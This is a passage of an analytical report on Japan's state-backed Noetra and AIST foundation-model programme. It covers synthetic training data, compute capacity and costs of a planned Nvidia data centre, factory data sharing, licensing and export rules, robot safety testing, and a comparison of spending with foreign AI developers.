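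The last step is essential. If the foundation model represents the sound of wear incorrectly, its artificial recordings will contain the same mistake, and a small model that scores very well on them could still fail in the factory. Ten real examples are also too few for a precise test, so the company would still need to collect more cases of real wear. Synthetic data is most useful for adding variety to something the company has already measured well.

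The company could also have the foundation model label recordings that nobody has examined. If the large model gives a recording an 80% chance of showing wear, the small one learns to give 80% too. This method, called distillation, gives the small model more information than a yes-or-no label would. A small model with 50 million parameters would need about 100 megabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a cheap computer beside the machine could run it.

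AIST has experience with artificial training data for images. *視覚基盤モデルの構築*, by AIST researcher Hirokatsu Kataoka, presents a method for generating images and their labels from mathematical formulas, which avoids copyright and ethical problems with real photographs. Kataoka also led a project with Oxford, summarised in *限られたラベル・データ・モダリティからのAI基盤モデル構築*. The team trained models on computer-generated moiré patterns, the ripples that appear when two fine grids overlap, and found that these models recognised noisy images better than models trained with earlier methods.

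This suggests that artificial data can be useful without looking real, because it can teach a model general skills before the model learns from a small amount of factory data. It does not show that a model can generate realistic recordings of a failing machine, which is much harder. Kataoka's team developed the methods for people without the computing power of large technology companies, so the methods could be particularly useful to the smaller Japanese manufacturers that adapt Noetra's model.

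### AIST's research and its partners

AIST's exploratory track is supposed to improve the models while Noetra builds them. METI reported from the July workshop that the track has five research areas, each with its own director.

| Research area | Director | Main themes |
|---|---|---|
| Principle discovery and efficiency | Daisuke Okanohara, Preferred Networks and Noetra | How models work internally, how knowledge carries over between fields, and how a model can keep learning |
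| Vision and 3D | Yoshihisa Ijiri, Noetra | General visual models, how people handle objects, and AI agents with a body |
| Speech and audio | Shinji Watanabe, Carnegie Mellon University | Speech, surrounding sounds, music and signals from the body |
| Robotics and digital twins | Yukiyasu Domae, AIST | Cooperation with people, learning across different robots, and adapting to change |
| Agents | Graham Neubig, Carnegie Mellon University | Real and virtual worlds, a user's own viewpoint, cooperation among many agents, and needs that users do not express |

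A digital twin is a computer model of a real machine or building that engineers keep up to date with measurements. Domae's group wants to develop a "collaborative VLA" (vision-language-action model) that would let people and robots share language, sight and actions. It also wants robots to learn from one another even if their bodies differ. This is difficult because an arm with six joints cannot simply copy the commands of an arm with seven. If robots could learn this way, a manufacturer could train one model on recordings from several brands of robot.

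Research on continual learning could be just as useful to a factory. A model that learns about a new cutter may get worse at judging old ones, because training changes the weights that hold its earlier knowledge. The usual remedy is to include old data in each round of training, which takes more computing power and requires the company to keep that data. Okanohara's group is looking for ways to let a model learn for longer without this loss.

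The foreign partners are only partly known. Two of the five directors teach at Carnegie Mellon, an American university with a long history in robotics. 蕃新聞 named only three of the 13 partner institutions it counted, including Oxford and Cambridge. CNRS could be the French partner that the industry minister mentioned, since it already runs a laboratory with AIST. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio sent video messages to the launch event, but METI's report on the event does not call either of them a partner.

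Okanohara and Ijiri work in both the exploratory and development tracks, so useful results from the research groups should reach Noetra's engineers quickly.

The overlap also complicates ownership, because the two tracks have different intellectual property rules. If Okanohara's research group finds a cheaper way to train a model and Noetra's engineers then make it work on a large scale, the contractors would need to agree which part of the method belongs to which track. Okanohara's own company could benefit from that decision. Keeping good records from the start would make such disputes much easier to settle.

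### What had the members already built?

Noetra is new, but its engineers have built language models before. Okanohara is co-founder and chief executive of Preferred Networks, which is also lending Noetra the head of development for its PLaMo models, Daisuke Tanaka.

Preferred Networks pre-trained PLaMo itself instead of adapting another developer's model. PLaMo-100B, a version from 2024, has 100 billion parameters. The latest version for businesses, PLaMo 3.0 Prime, came out in June 2026, according to Asia Times. The company also sells a mobile robot called Kachaka and control systems for oil refineries.

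SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions makes the Sarashina models. In November 2024 it published Sarashina2-8x70B, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses only some of them for each token. A trillion-parameter model would be about 2.5 times as large. In October 2026, SB Intuitions opened a free trial service with six models and a chat function (林, 2026, *国産AI「Sarashina」が無料で試せるWebサイト、ソフトバンク子会社が公開 6つのAIモデルが呼び出せるAPIも*).

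NEC announced a Japanese language model with 13 billion parameters in 2023 and later sold its models under the name cotomi. It designed the 2023 model to run on modest computers, so its experience may be especially useful when Noetra makes smaller versions for factories.

Model size is a poor measure of quality, because a newer, smaller model can easily be better than an older, larger one. Good scores in Japanese would also be weak evidence of how well a team can build a world model. The members' experience is strongest for Noetra's first stage and weakest for its last, although Preferred Networks' work on robots and AIST's research on images and three-dimensional data partly make up for the weakness in the last stage.

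### How far had Noetra got by December 2026?

Noetra does not appear to have released a model as of early December 2026, so there are no test results to compare with METI's aim for the first one. Under METI's target of at least one release each fiscal year, Noetra has until 31 March 2027 to release it.

In July, Noetra was still building its team. Ijiri told the workshop that it planned to have about 100 engineers and researchers in fiscal 2026, the same number SiliconANGLE had reported in April. Noetra would recruit and train people first, then divide them among departments for language models, omni-modal models, world models and strategic research. Even at 30 million yen a person, 100 people would cost 3 billion yen a year, less than 1% of the programme's first-year budget.

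Four months is a short time to pre-train a large model, train it to reason and test it, unless Noetra started well before December. Noetra could save time by continuing the training of PLaMo or Sarashina. But those models belong to its investors, and NEDO intends to own the rights to Noetra's models, so the companies would first have to agree on terms. Training a model from scratch would avoid that problem and give the new team more practice, but the first release might then have to be fairly small.

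## What computers will train the models?

Noetra plans to train its larger models in its own AI data centre, which should open in June 2028 with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. Until then it will rent computers in Japan and train at least its first release on them.

### The planned data centre

NVIDIA (2026) announced the project on 16 July 2026, the day of the companies' joint statement. The data centre will have 27,500 Rubin GPUs, 13,750 Vera CPUs (general-purpose processors that prepare data and direct the GPUs) and 140 megawatts of capacity. That is about 5 kilowatts per GPU, which presumably includes power for the CPUs, network and cooling. Construction should begin in April 2027.

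Nvidia sells these chips in racks called Vera Rubin NVL72, each with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The grouping matters because a large model does not fit on one GPU. With common training methods, each parameter needs about 16 bytes of memory for its value and the numbers used to adjust it, so a trillion-parameter model needs about 16 terabytes. Engineers therefore spread the model over many GPUs, which have to exchange results at every step. Fast links connect the GPUs within a rack, and a slower Ethernet network connects the racks.

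Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure* reports 382 racks. They would hold 27,504 GPUs, so the announced GPU count is probably rounded.

Neither company has disclosed the cost. Tom's Hardware cites quotes of 5 to 7 million dollars per rack, or 1.9 to 2.7 billion dollars for all the racks. At 160 yen to the dollar, the total is roughly 300 to 430 billion yen, about as much as the programme's first-year budget. This estimate excludes the building and the power supply.

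Electricity is a smaller expense. Running at full power all year, the data centre would use about 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours. At an assumed price of 20 yen per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about 25 billion yen a year.

### Is the site in Sakai?

Neither Nvidia nor Noetra has named the site. Press reports place it in Sakai, near Osaka, where SoftBank Corp. is turning a former Sharp display factory into a data centre. SoftBank's *Activating AI for Society* (May 2026), published two months before Noetra's announcement, described a data centre at Sakai with 140 megawatts of power and 110 exaFLOPS (110 billion billion operations a second) of computing performance. That is exactly 4 petaFLOPS (4 million billion operations a second) per GPU if there are 27,500 GPUs, so SoftBank may well have been describing the same machine.

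The dates match less well. SoftBank aims to open the Sakai centre in fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028, about three months before Noetra's date. SoftBank also presented Sakai as a base for its own cloud services, and in August it distinguished its own data centres from the system that will hold Noetra's GPUs. Sakai could have room for both uses. According to Data Center Dynamics, SoftBank planned 150 megawatts at first and said the site could expand to 400. Sakai is the most likely location, but the companies have not confirmed it.

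If the GPUs do go there, the government will own them, but SoftBank will own the land and buildings, which it agreed to buy from Sharp for 676 million dollars. This would make it harder for NEDO to use its right to keep the equipment and replace the team. NEDO would need SoftBank's agreement to keep using the building, or it would have to move 382 liquid-cooled racks to another site with enough power. A long lease that NEDO could transfer to a new contractor would largely solve this problem.

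### How large a model could it train?

A rough estimate of training capacity multiplies four numbers:

capacity = GPUs × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

The estimate here rests on these assumptions:

- All 27,500 GPUs work on one model.
- Each GPU can perform 4 petaFLOPS, the figure implied by SoftBank's plan for Sakai. SoftBank's *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for FY2025* (2026) equates the 110 exaFLOPS with 100,000 of Nvidia's older H200 GPUs, or 1.1 petaFLOPS each. This is close to the H200's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training, so the Sakai figure probably refers to 16-bit arithmetic too.
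- Utilisation is 35%, because GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.
- Training lasts 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds.

The result is 27,500 × (4 × 10¹⁵) × 0.35 × (7.78 × 10⁶), or about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

The usual estimate of the number of operations needed to train a model is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Active parameters are the weights the model uses for a given token. For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct the weights. Noetra has not announced the size of any model, so the three in the table are only illustrations.

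| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations needed | Time on the full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters, all active | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | 2 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, a tenth active | 100 billion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 5 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, all active | 1 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 54 days |

The data centre would be large enough for any of these. Even if Noetra could afford only half the GPUs and achieved only 20% utilisation, the second model would take less than three weeks. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise, could at least halve the times.

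These times cover only one successful pre-training run. Developers also use a lot of computing power on experiments, failed runs, training in reasoning and producing synthetic data, and Noetra's engineers will have to share the machine among several models. Even so, Noetra may find it harder to collect enough data than to process it. At two images a second and 196 tokens per image, an hour of video gives 1.4 million tokens. At that rate, 1,000 factory cameras recording day and night would take almost two and a half years to collect 30 trillion tokens.

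### How does it compare with other data centres?

Japan's leading public AI computer is AIST's ABCI 3.0. *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026), an analysis by the market research firm IDC, puts the theoretical 8-bit performance of Noetra's system at no less than 30 times that of ABCI 3.0. At the same utilisation, a job that took 90 days on Noetra's system would take more than seven years on all of ABCI 3.0. IDC also calculates that the programme's first-year funding equals more than half of Japan's AI infrastructure market in 2025.

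The project is small by international standards. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) describes a planned site with 8 gigawatts of computing capacity, about 57 times Noetra's 140 megawatts. SoftBank Group's energy business, SB Energy, will build and own the site, and OpenAI will lease it for ten years. The site is not yet operating, so it shows what the largest American developers are planning rather than what they have today. SoftBank Corp. said in May that its planned data centres at Sakai and at Tomakomai, in Hokkaido, were "not excessive by global standards".

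### What will Noetra use until June 2028?

The joint statement on Honda's website does not name the Japanese providers whose computers Noetra will use first. SoftBank Corp. and AIST are the obvious candidates, because both are involved in the project and run large systems of Nvidia GPUs.

In July 2025, SoftBank reported that its AI computing platform had passed 10,000 GPUs, with a combined 13.7 exaFLOPS (SoftBank, 2025). That December, it launched another system with newer chips, to rent to customers and to develop its Sarashina language models (SoftBank, 2025). The Tomakomai data centre should add 50 megawatts by March 2027. In a February 2026 SoftBank interview, an employee estimated that the project was 60 to 70% complete, counting the years of design and negotiation as well as construction (SoftBank, 2026).

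AIST's ABCI 3.0 would suit the exploratory track. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (2024), which won the contract to build it, describes it as a cloud service for companies, government bodies and universities, so AIST could let Noetra use it without building anything new.

These machines are big enough to train a useful first model, provided Noetra gets a large share of them. If it had all of the platform that SoftBank described in July 2025, it could train the trillion-parameter model with a tenth of its parameters active in about six weeks. This again assumes 35% utilisation, and that the platform's 13.7 exaFLOPS also refers to 16-bit arithmetic. With a tenth of the platform, that model would take more than 14 months, and even the 100-billion-parameter model would take almost five months. Noetra has to release its first model by the end of March 2027, so the amount of computing it has rented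 probably matters more to that model than anything planned for 2028. Neither Noetra nor METI has published that amount.

### Nine months before the 2029 deadline

NEDO wants the model for text, images, video and sound by March 2029, about nine months after the data centre opens. A new system of this size rarely works at full capacity on the first day, because engineers have to find faulty chips, cables and cooling parts. NVIDIA wrote that the data centre would support trillion-parameter training "as the AI factory expands", which suggests the racks may arrive in stages. If testing took three months and the main training run another three, Noetra would have three months left to fine-tune, check and release the model.

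The schedule is tight but feasible. Judging by the table, a model with 100 billion active parameters would need only days of pre-training on the full system, so Noetra could repeat a failed run. It could also test its methods on rented computers first and keep the new data centre for the largest runs. A construction delay would be more serious. If the data centre opened six months late, Noetra would probably have to train the 2029 model mostly on rented computers, and the most expensive part of the programme would contribute little to its main intermediate target.

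Noetra's Rubin chips will no longer be new by 2028. Nvidia had reported by August 2026 that Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and other cloud companies, almost two years before Noetra expects to switch on its own. Nvidia has also presented a successor, Rubin Ultra, and says a new rack design called Kyber will connect 576 of these GPUs, eight times as many as one of Noetra's racks holds. Foreign developers will probably be using Rubin Ultra GPUs by the time Noetra's data centre opens.

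Noetra can still train a good model on older chips, since the number of operations it needs stays the same, but competitors with newer chips can do more with the same money and electricity. Buying late also has advantages, because other customers will have found many of the early faults and improved the software. If Noetra waited for Rubin Ultra, it might get better chips but would risk missing the 2029 target. It could reasonably keep the Rubin order for that target and save some of the later budget for newer chips, which would help with the final model due in 2031.

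### Does a Nvidia data centre make Japan less dependent?

The programme is meant to reduce Japan's dependence on foreign AI, but almost all of its main computing equipment will come from the American company Nvidia. According to the headline of The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots*, Nvidia "is supplying all of it". Nvidia provides the GPUs, the CPUs, the network and the reference design for the building. It also offers training software, and its own open robot models alongside Noetra's. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips, so the supply also depends on Taiwan.

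Japan has no domestic replacement on this scale. Even FugakuNEXT, the $740 million scientific supercomputer planned for around 2030, is a joint project of the research institute RIKEN, Fujitsu and Nvidia, as Tom's Hardware notes. Preferred Networks designs AI chips, but training a very large model on them would first require adapting much of the software, adding technical risk to a project with an already difficult schedule.

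The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Japan is a close ally, so similar restrictions on Japan are unlikely. But the American order of June 2026 that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models did not exempt allies, and the department that issued it also controls chip exports.

Such an order could leave Noetra with an empty building if it came before the GPUs were delivered. If it came later, the GPUs would keep working, because Noetra does not need Nvidia's permission to run them. But Noetra would gradually lose access to spare parts, software updates and new chips, and the system would fall behind over several years. The programme is therefore most vulnerable from now until mid-2028, while it is committed to a design but does not yet have the machines.

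SoftBank and some outside analysts argue that control of the data and the model matters more than where the chips come from. At the August results briefing, SoftBank said Japan needs both domestic AI models and domestic data centres if its manufacturers are to use their know-how within the country, but it did not mention domestic chips. Shinya Kato, the analyst who wrote the IDC article, thinks Japan has secured something between full independence and subordination. In his view, Japan has handed control of the computing to Nvidia while trying to keep ownership of the factory data and the models. He also warns that using Nvidia's technology could deepen Japan's dependence on the company.

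This argument is convincing for a factory that already uses the finished model. Blocking a chip sale would not stop its production line, and engineers could move a small model to another manufacturer's chips.

It is weaker for the developer, because Noetra will need new chips every few years to keep improving its models. An export ban would affect Noetra as a cut-off would affect a user, but more slowly. Adapting a foreign open model would also give companies control of their data and weights. Noetra adds the ability to train the next model in Japan, but that ability depends on Nvidia.

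Japan could reduce the risk without making its own GPUs. Noetra could take delivery early, keep a stock of spare parts, and write its software so that it also runs on other chips. Writing the software this way would take engineering time now, but it would give NEDO some bargaining power when it next buys equipment.

### SoftBank's own data centres

SoftBank Corp. is also building data centres for its own business. According to the Yomiuri Shimbun's report on the planned programme, SoftBank would spend 2 trillion yen on them, twice the state's expected contribution to Noetra and AIST. SoftBank's published plans do not show that it has set aside this much. According to the briefing in May, the company expects capital expenditure to average 410 billion yen a year, which also covers submarine cables and mobile base stations. Two trillion yen would be almost five years of that spending. SoftBank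 has a separate 1 trillion yen for strategic investments from fiscal 2026 to 2028, but it has already planned uses for 300 billion of it.

Much of the money would therefore have to come from outside. At the same briefing, SoftBank said it did not intend to make all its AI investments on its own balance sheet and might use partners or external capital. It also planned to choose carefully when to speed up investment. The 2 trillion yen is best understood as a reported ambition.

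SoftBank wants to become a "neocloud", a company that fills its data centres with its own GPUs and rents out the computing power, which earns a higher margin than renting out only the building. SoftBank wants Tomakomai to eventually have several times the computing capacity of Sakai, although the first stage will be smaller.

If the 140 megawatts at Sakai are the same 140 megawatts that Nvidia announced for Noetra, adding the capacity of SoftBank's plan to that of the public programme would count the site twice. In May, SoftBank estimated that the new businesses it was considering at Sakai would need less than 100 billion yen of investment in total. That is well below the price of 382 Rubin racks, so SoftBank may expect someone else to buy the chips. But the estimate may leave out equipment that SoftBank had already budgeted for or planned to finance through partners.

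SoftBank may also make AI servers at Sakai. It was undecided in May, but by its June shareholders' meeting it planned to assemble them there from fiscal 2027 (SoftBank, 2026). Tu (2026), in *SoftBank leads Japan's sovereign AI push, with Foxconn eyeing the compute backbone*, called Foxconn a likely infrastructure partner for the national project. Foxconn is a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer and the parent company of Sharp, one of Noetra's investors. Assembly in Japan would make repairs easier and create some local expertise, but the servers would still need imported GPUs.

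SoftBank Corp. is also expanding abroad. In July 2026 it set up SB Neo, a company for cloud computing in the United States. It owns 51% of SB Neo, and SoftBank Group owns 49%. According to SoftBank, it had also invested 1 billion dollars in SB Energy, the builder of OpenAI's Ohio data centre, and agreed in July to sell the stake at a base price of 1.5 billion dollars. In August SoftBank Corp. said it might give priority to projects in Japan if it could not arrange suitable loans for the American business.

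## Will companies share their data and use the models?

Noetra needs factory data that is not on the web, but the companies that hold it compete with one another and may not want to share it. They may also decide not to use the finished models, because they can already download foreign ones for free. METI has a target for how many companies use the models, but none for how much data they contribute.

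### Why would a company refuse?

In a July 2026 presentation, *経済産業省のAI政策のご紹介*, METI estimated that 60% of the data in circulation worldwide comes from workplaces, and said much of it is not yet in a form AI can use. Without workplace data, Noetra's models would offer factories little that foreign models do not.

The data is sensitive because it could reveal a company's methods to its rivals. Machine-tool makers, for example, program their controllers to correct for heat. Steel expands by about 12 micrometres per metre for each degree, so a half-metre part that warms by five degrees grows by 30 micrometres, enough to spoil a precise cut. A rival with a log of the temperatures and corrections could work out much of the correction method. Noetra's investors include competitors: Okuma, DMG Mori and Yamazaki Mazak in machine tools, and Fanuc and Yaskawa in industrial robots.

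Keeping the raw logs secret would solve only part of the problem. Models sometimes memorise pieces of their training data, and a rival with the weights could try to extract them. Even if no log leaked, a model trained on one maker's corrections could help other makers make similar ones. The company with the best data would therefore give up the most, unless someone paid it. Neither METI nor Noetra seems to have announced any payment for data.

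A company that shares its data could also lose trade secret protection, because Japanese law protects a trade secret only while its owner manages it as a secret. *Before You Hand a Drawing to an AI* (Hamamoto, 2026), an article on an AI vendor's website, says that under guidelines METI revised in March 2025, a company that gives information to a generative AI provider may no longer count as keeping it secret. A good confidentiality agreement with Noetra should reduce this risk. Some of the data may also belong to a manufacturer's customers, who would have to agree to share it.

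### How can companies use the data without giving it to rivals?

Each company could download Noetra's weights, train the model on its own computers and keep the resulting model. NEDO has funded a similar arrangement under GENIAC. The AI company ABEJA planned to publish its base model but keep any model trained on a client's data private, according to NEDO's summary of the project.

This protects the company well, but the data does not improve Noetra's general model. If all 44 investors did only this, Noetra would have to rely on data from elsewhere to make the general model better at factory work.

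Noetra could also keep each company's data in a separate store. Its training software could read every store, so the general model would learn from all the data, but no investor could open another's store. The companies would still have to trust the people running the training, many of whom are on loan from competitors. Shinya Kato, the IDC analyst, argues that the investors first need rules on where Noetra stores data, how Noetra protects it and who can access it.

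Federated training leaves the data where it is:

1. Noetra sends the current model to each company.
2. Each company trains it on its own data and records how much each weight changed.
3. The companies send back only these changes.
4. Noetra averages the changes, counting companies with more data more heavily, and sends out the updated model.

For each weight, the calculation is:

new weight = old weight + Σ (*n*ₖ / *n*) × Δₖ

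Here *n*ₖ is the number of recordings at company *k*, *n* is the total number, and Δₖ is the change that company *k* found. Suppose one company has 6,000 recordings and raises a weight by 0.05, while another has 4,000 and lowers it by 0.02. The combined change is 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.02, or an increase of 0.022.

The changes can still reveal something about the data. To prevent this, the first company can add a secret random number to its contribution and the second can subtract the same number from its own. Noetra then sees two figures that are meaningless on their own but still add up to the correct total.

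The main obstacle is computing power. Every participating company would need about 1.6 terabytes of memory to train all of a 100-billion-parameter model. They could instead train a small add-on of perhaps 100 million parameters, but it would learn less. Averaging also works poorly when the data differs too much, as it would between a steel mill and a parcel warehouse.

METI and NEDO have clearly adopted only the first option, training inside each company on released weights. Neither they nor Noetra seems to have announced separate data stores or federated training. The winning proposal probably covers data protection, because NEDO asked applicants how they would manage information and prevent technology leaks, but NEDO has not published that part. Noetra can build its first language model without factory data, but if it wants to train the 2029 model on data from its investors' factories,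 it will need rules for handling that data well before then.

AIST has worked on a way to avoid using company secrets. Satoh says its earlier physical AI project uses automatically generated data and open development tools so that outsiders can see how the researchers built the model. But generated data is a poor source of information about effects that only the factories have measured.

### What is METI doing to prepare factory data?

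METI is paying through GENIAC for nine data projects, chosen in May 2026, that are meant to make records from manufacturing and other industries "AI-ready". The contractors have one year to develop methods, test them on real data and share what they learn. Hitachi, for example, is developing software that converts data between formats and checks that it is complete. Stockmark is building an AI interviewer to record what skilled workers know but have never written down.

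GENIAC also funds new datasets. These are the main ones for factories and homes in METI's July presentation:

| Data | Planned amount |
|---|---|
| Touch, vision and movement in factory handwork, recorded jointly by Kawasaki, Yaskawa and Fanuc | About 5,000 hours |
| Factory work from the worker's viewpoint, and robot movements | About 8,000 and 2,000 hours |
| Machine condition, processing and quality at about 100 companies | 100 terabytes |
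| Production records and plans | More than 10 factories and 600 machines |
| Drawings and production logs, and videos of skilled work | About 10,000 items and 1,500 hours |
| Robot movements in 35 homes | About 7,000 hours |

The joint project by Kawasaki, Yaskawa and Fanuc is the best evidence that rivals will share data. But the companies are making new recordings of manual work, which are much less sensitive than years of production logs. The dataset is also small. Atom, the humanoid robot developer, wants 30 times as much data for its own model, or 150,000 hours.

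METI does not say in the presentation whether Noetra will receive any of these datasets, but in July GENIAC participants discussed possibly cooperating with Noetra's project.

### Who will get the weights, and at what price?

In its basic plan, NEDO promises the weights to companies that develop or use models in Japan. It expects Noetra to keep promoting the models after the programme ends. NEDO's summary of the winning proposal also mentions "managed" publication, which probably means users will have to register or accept a licence.

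NEDO has not said exactly who qualifies. It is unclear, for instance, whether a foreign carmaker's Japanese subsidiary could get the weights, or whether Honda could use them in its American factories.

There is no published price either. The only fee the contract terms mention is for Noetra's use of intellectual property that NEDO owns, and Noetra can ask NEDO to reduce it. A high price would work against the ministry's aim of wide use, because many foreign open models are free.

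Export controls come from the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. NEDO explains in its application guidelines that a company needs the industry minister's permission to give listed technology to someone abroad, or to a resident of Japan who is under strong foreign influence. It may also need permission for unlisted technology that could have a military use. The rules cover technology shared by USB drive, by email or through training visiting researchers. NEDO does not say whether Noetra's weights would count as listed technology.

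蕃新聞 reported that Noetra would open its models to Japanese companies in line with the "revised" act. The latest revision, from June 2026, concerns foreign investment in Japan, not technology exports, according to *外為法改正（対内直接投資管理制度の見直し）* (2026), by the trade-control body CISTEC. It could still matter if a foreign investor tried to take control of a Japanese company that held the models' weights. The revision extends screening to some indirect acquisitions, in which the investor takes over another foreign company that owns shares in the Japanese company.

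### Can a model be open only within Japan?

A 100-billion-parameter model takes up about 200 gigabytes, so it fits on a portable drive. Once hundreds of companies have the model, a copy could easily reach a foreign competitor. Noetra could put a hidden mark in each copy to trace leaks, and NEDO could take legal action against a company that broke its licence. These measures would discourage leaks but would not recover a leaked model.

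Legitimate exports are a harder problem. A Japanese manufacturer might train a small model from Noetra's and install it in robots that it sells in Germany. The government wants Japan to have more than 30% of the world market for AI robots, so it can hardly keep every such model in Japan. NEDO will have to decide which adapted models companies can take abroad. Japanese export rules generally exempt technology that is available to everyone, so publishing the weights worldwide might be legally simpler than restricting them to Japan.

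Other publicly funded developers have chosen worldwide release. In an earlier NEDO project, two companies planned to publish a language model for tourism on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download models, according to NEDO's *観光業向け多言語LLM開発・事業成果概要*. In South Korea's national programme, a light version of the Solar Open 2 model has passed 80,000 downloads there, according to Nota AI (2026), a company that helped make the model more efficient. In a statement that 今泉 quotes, Nvidia called Noetra's planned models "open" and did not mention a limit to Japan.

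A restriction makes the most sense for models trained on confidential factory data. It would achieve little for Noetra's first language model, which is meant only to match existing open models. Noetra could release that model worldwide so that more people can look for faults in it, and restrict the later ones.

### Who will test the models for safety?

Noetra, METI and NEDO do not appear to have published a plan for testing the safety of models that will control machines. The measures in NEDO's basic plan cover knowledge, reasoning and the handling of several kinds of data. NEDO's questions for the selection panel covered technology leaks but not injuries. A plan may still come, because NEDO wants the project to develop ways of evaluating models on real-world tasks, and Noetra named safety as a research topic in July.

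AIST already has suitable experience. In May 2026, it and four other organisations published a quality guideline and evaluation procedures for multimodal AI, according to Washinmura's *Establishment of an AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans* (2026). The work was part of a separate NEDO project, and AIST has not announced that it will apply the results to Noetra's models.

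The testing could take a long time. If a robot completes *N* independent attempts without a dangerous failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its rate of such failures is below about 3/*N*. To show a rate below one in a million, they need about 3 million attempts without a dangerous failure. At ten seconds each, that would take one robot 347 days working continuously. Engineers can save time with more robots or simulations, but a simulation may not include the unusual event that causes an accident.

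Noetra cannot do all of this testing itself, because further training can change how a model behaves. Each manufacturer would have to test its adapted version on its own robots. Each robot should also have a separate safety system that stops it when a person comes too close, regardless of the model's output. If Noetra published its own tests and the failures it found, manufacturers would know which problems to check for first.

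### How hard is the 80% target?

METI wants at least 80% of the companies putting physical AI into practice to use Noetra's models by fiscal 2030. The target covers only companies that receive a certain amount of state support.

These companies are much easier to reach than the rest of the market. METI helps choose them and already brings many of them together through GENIAC. It could even require future grant recipients to use Noetra's models, though it has not announced such a rule.

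Suppose 1,000 Japanese companies work on physical AI and 50 of them receive support. If 40 of those 50 use Noetra's models and no other company does, METI meets its target with only 4% of the companies using the models. Training on synthetic data from the models also counts as use, so a company could qualify by training on a single batch, even if all its robots run on a foreign model.

The target is still useful as a minimum, since a model that even subsidised companies avoid would have failed. METI can also collect reliable figures more easily from companies it supports. But the number of unsubsidised companies that use the models, and of robots they sell with them, would be a much better measure of demand.

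That demand may grow slowly. Japanese companies lag in adopting generative AI, and METI says organisations lag more than individual workers do. IDC expects Japan's market for commercial humanoid robots to grow from 14.2 billion yen in 2027 to more than 47 billion in 2030. The 2030 figure is about an eighth of the programme's first-year budget, though humanoids are a small part of robotics. IDC also expects the number of humanoids sold each year to rise more than fivefold over those years. The average price would then fall by about a third, which would leave manufacturers less money from each robot to pay for a model.

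### Are the robot makers choosing Nvidia instead?

In the week of Noetra's launch in July 2026, Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries committed to building on Nvidia's open models, Cosmos and Isaac GR00T, according to IDC. Cosmos is a family of world models, and GR00T turns images and instructions into robot movements. Planned uses in the robot industry include factory automation, elderly care, surgical assistance and retail.

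All three companies have also invested in Noetra, but this does not commit them to using its models. FANUC's *Investment in Noetra Corp. to Support the Development of a Japan-Developed Multimodal* (2026) says the company supports Noetra's vision and wants to learn more about the technology, but it does not promise data or say that FANUC will use the model. For the smaller investors, a stake is a cheap way to follow Noetra's progress while using Nvidia's models.

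Noetra's final model would compete directly with Cosmos, because both are meant to predict the physical world. GR00T is more of a complement. A robot maker could use Noetra's first model to interpret a spoken Japanese instruction and GR00T to carry out the movement, or train GR00T further on synthetic data from Noetra's later models.

Noetra loses little for now when robot makers use Cosmos, because it has no alternative to offer. But NEDO's deadline for the final model is March 2031. By then, the robot makers could have spent almost five years building software, tests and safety procedures around Nvidia's models. They could reuse their recordings to train a Japanese model, but would have to redo much of the other work. Noetra could make switching easier by supporting the same data formats and simulation tools from the start. Otherwise, its model would have to be clearly better than Nvidia's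 for them to switch.

### Will 44 investors pull the model in different directions?

Kato warns that the model could end up "optimal for no one" if each investor demands priority for its own products or field. FACTA raised a similar concern. theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty Just Grew a Body* argues that success depends on pooling the rivals' data without revealing the secrets that make each competitive. Its author, Amit Eyal Govrin, has a commercial interest in this argument because he runs a company that sells AI systems that customers control.

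The investors need different things. A steelmaker may want a model that interprets furnace temperatures, a delivery company one that recognises damaged parcels, and a bank one that reads contracts. Noetra's engineers and computing time are limited. If it divided its specialised training data equally among the 44 investors, each would get about 2.3%.

Neither Noetra nor METI seems to have answered this criticism directly. In the launch statement on Honda's website, Noetra says only that all the investors share its vision and business strategy. The programme's design answers the criticism better, because the steelmaker and the delivery company can add what they need in their own specialised versions. NEDO sets the targets with METI and will own the model. It also asked the selection panel to check that the team had clear decision-makers, and says it is commissioning outside advice on technical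 trends and changes to the plan.

These arrangements should work well against the 40 smaller investors, which have little power to make demands. They are less reassuring about the four core members, which have larger stakes, and about METI, which wants AI robots in 18 sectors. Kato suggests judging Noetra's discipline by what the company leaves out of its first model.

He also worries that companies will take part half-heartedly, without deciding what they want from the project. This seems the greater danger for most of the investors, because their stakes are so small that they have little reason to fight over the model's design or share their best data.

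## Can a programme of this size keep up with its rivals?

Japanese manufacturers will compare Noetra's models with those foreign developers offer by the end of the decade, and some of those developers spend many times as much as the programme does. The programme has about 2.4 billion dollars for its first year. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent about four times that on computing in the three months from July to September 2026.

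### How much do American laboratories spend?

Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses were $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). They were about $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, according to *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's growth.

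| Spending | Billion dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Noetra and AIST, budget for fiscal 2026 | 2.4 |
| Noetra and AIST, five-year average if the total is 1 trillion yen | 1.2 |
| Noetra and AIST, five-year average if the total is 1.8 trillion yen | 2.2 |
| Anthropic, computing, at the average rate of January to September 2026 | 25 |
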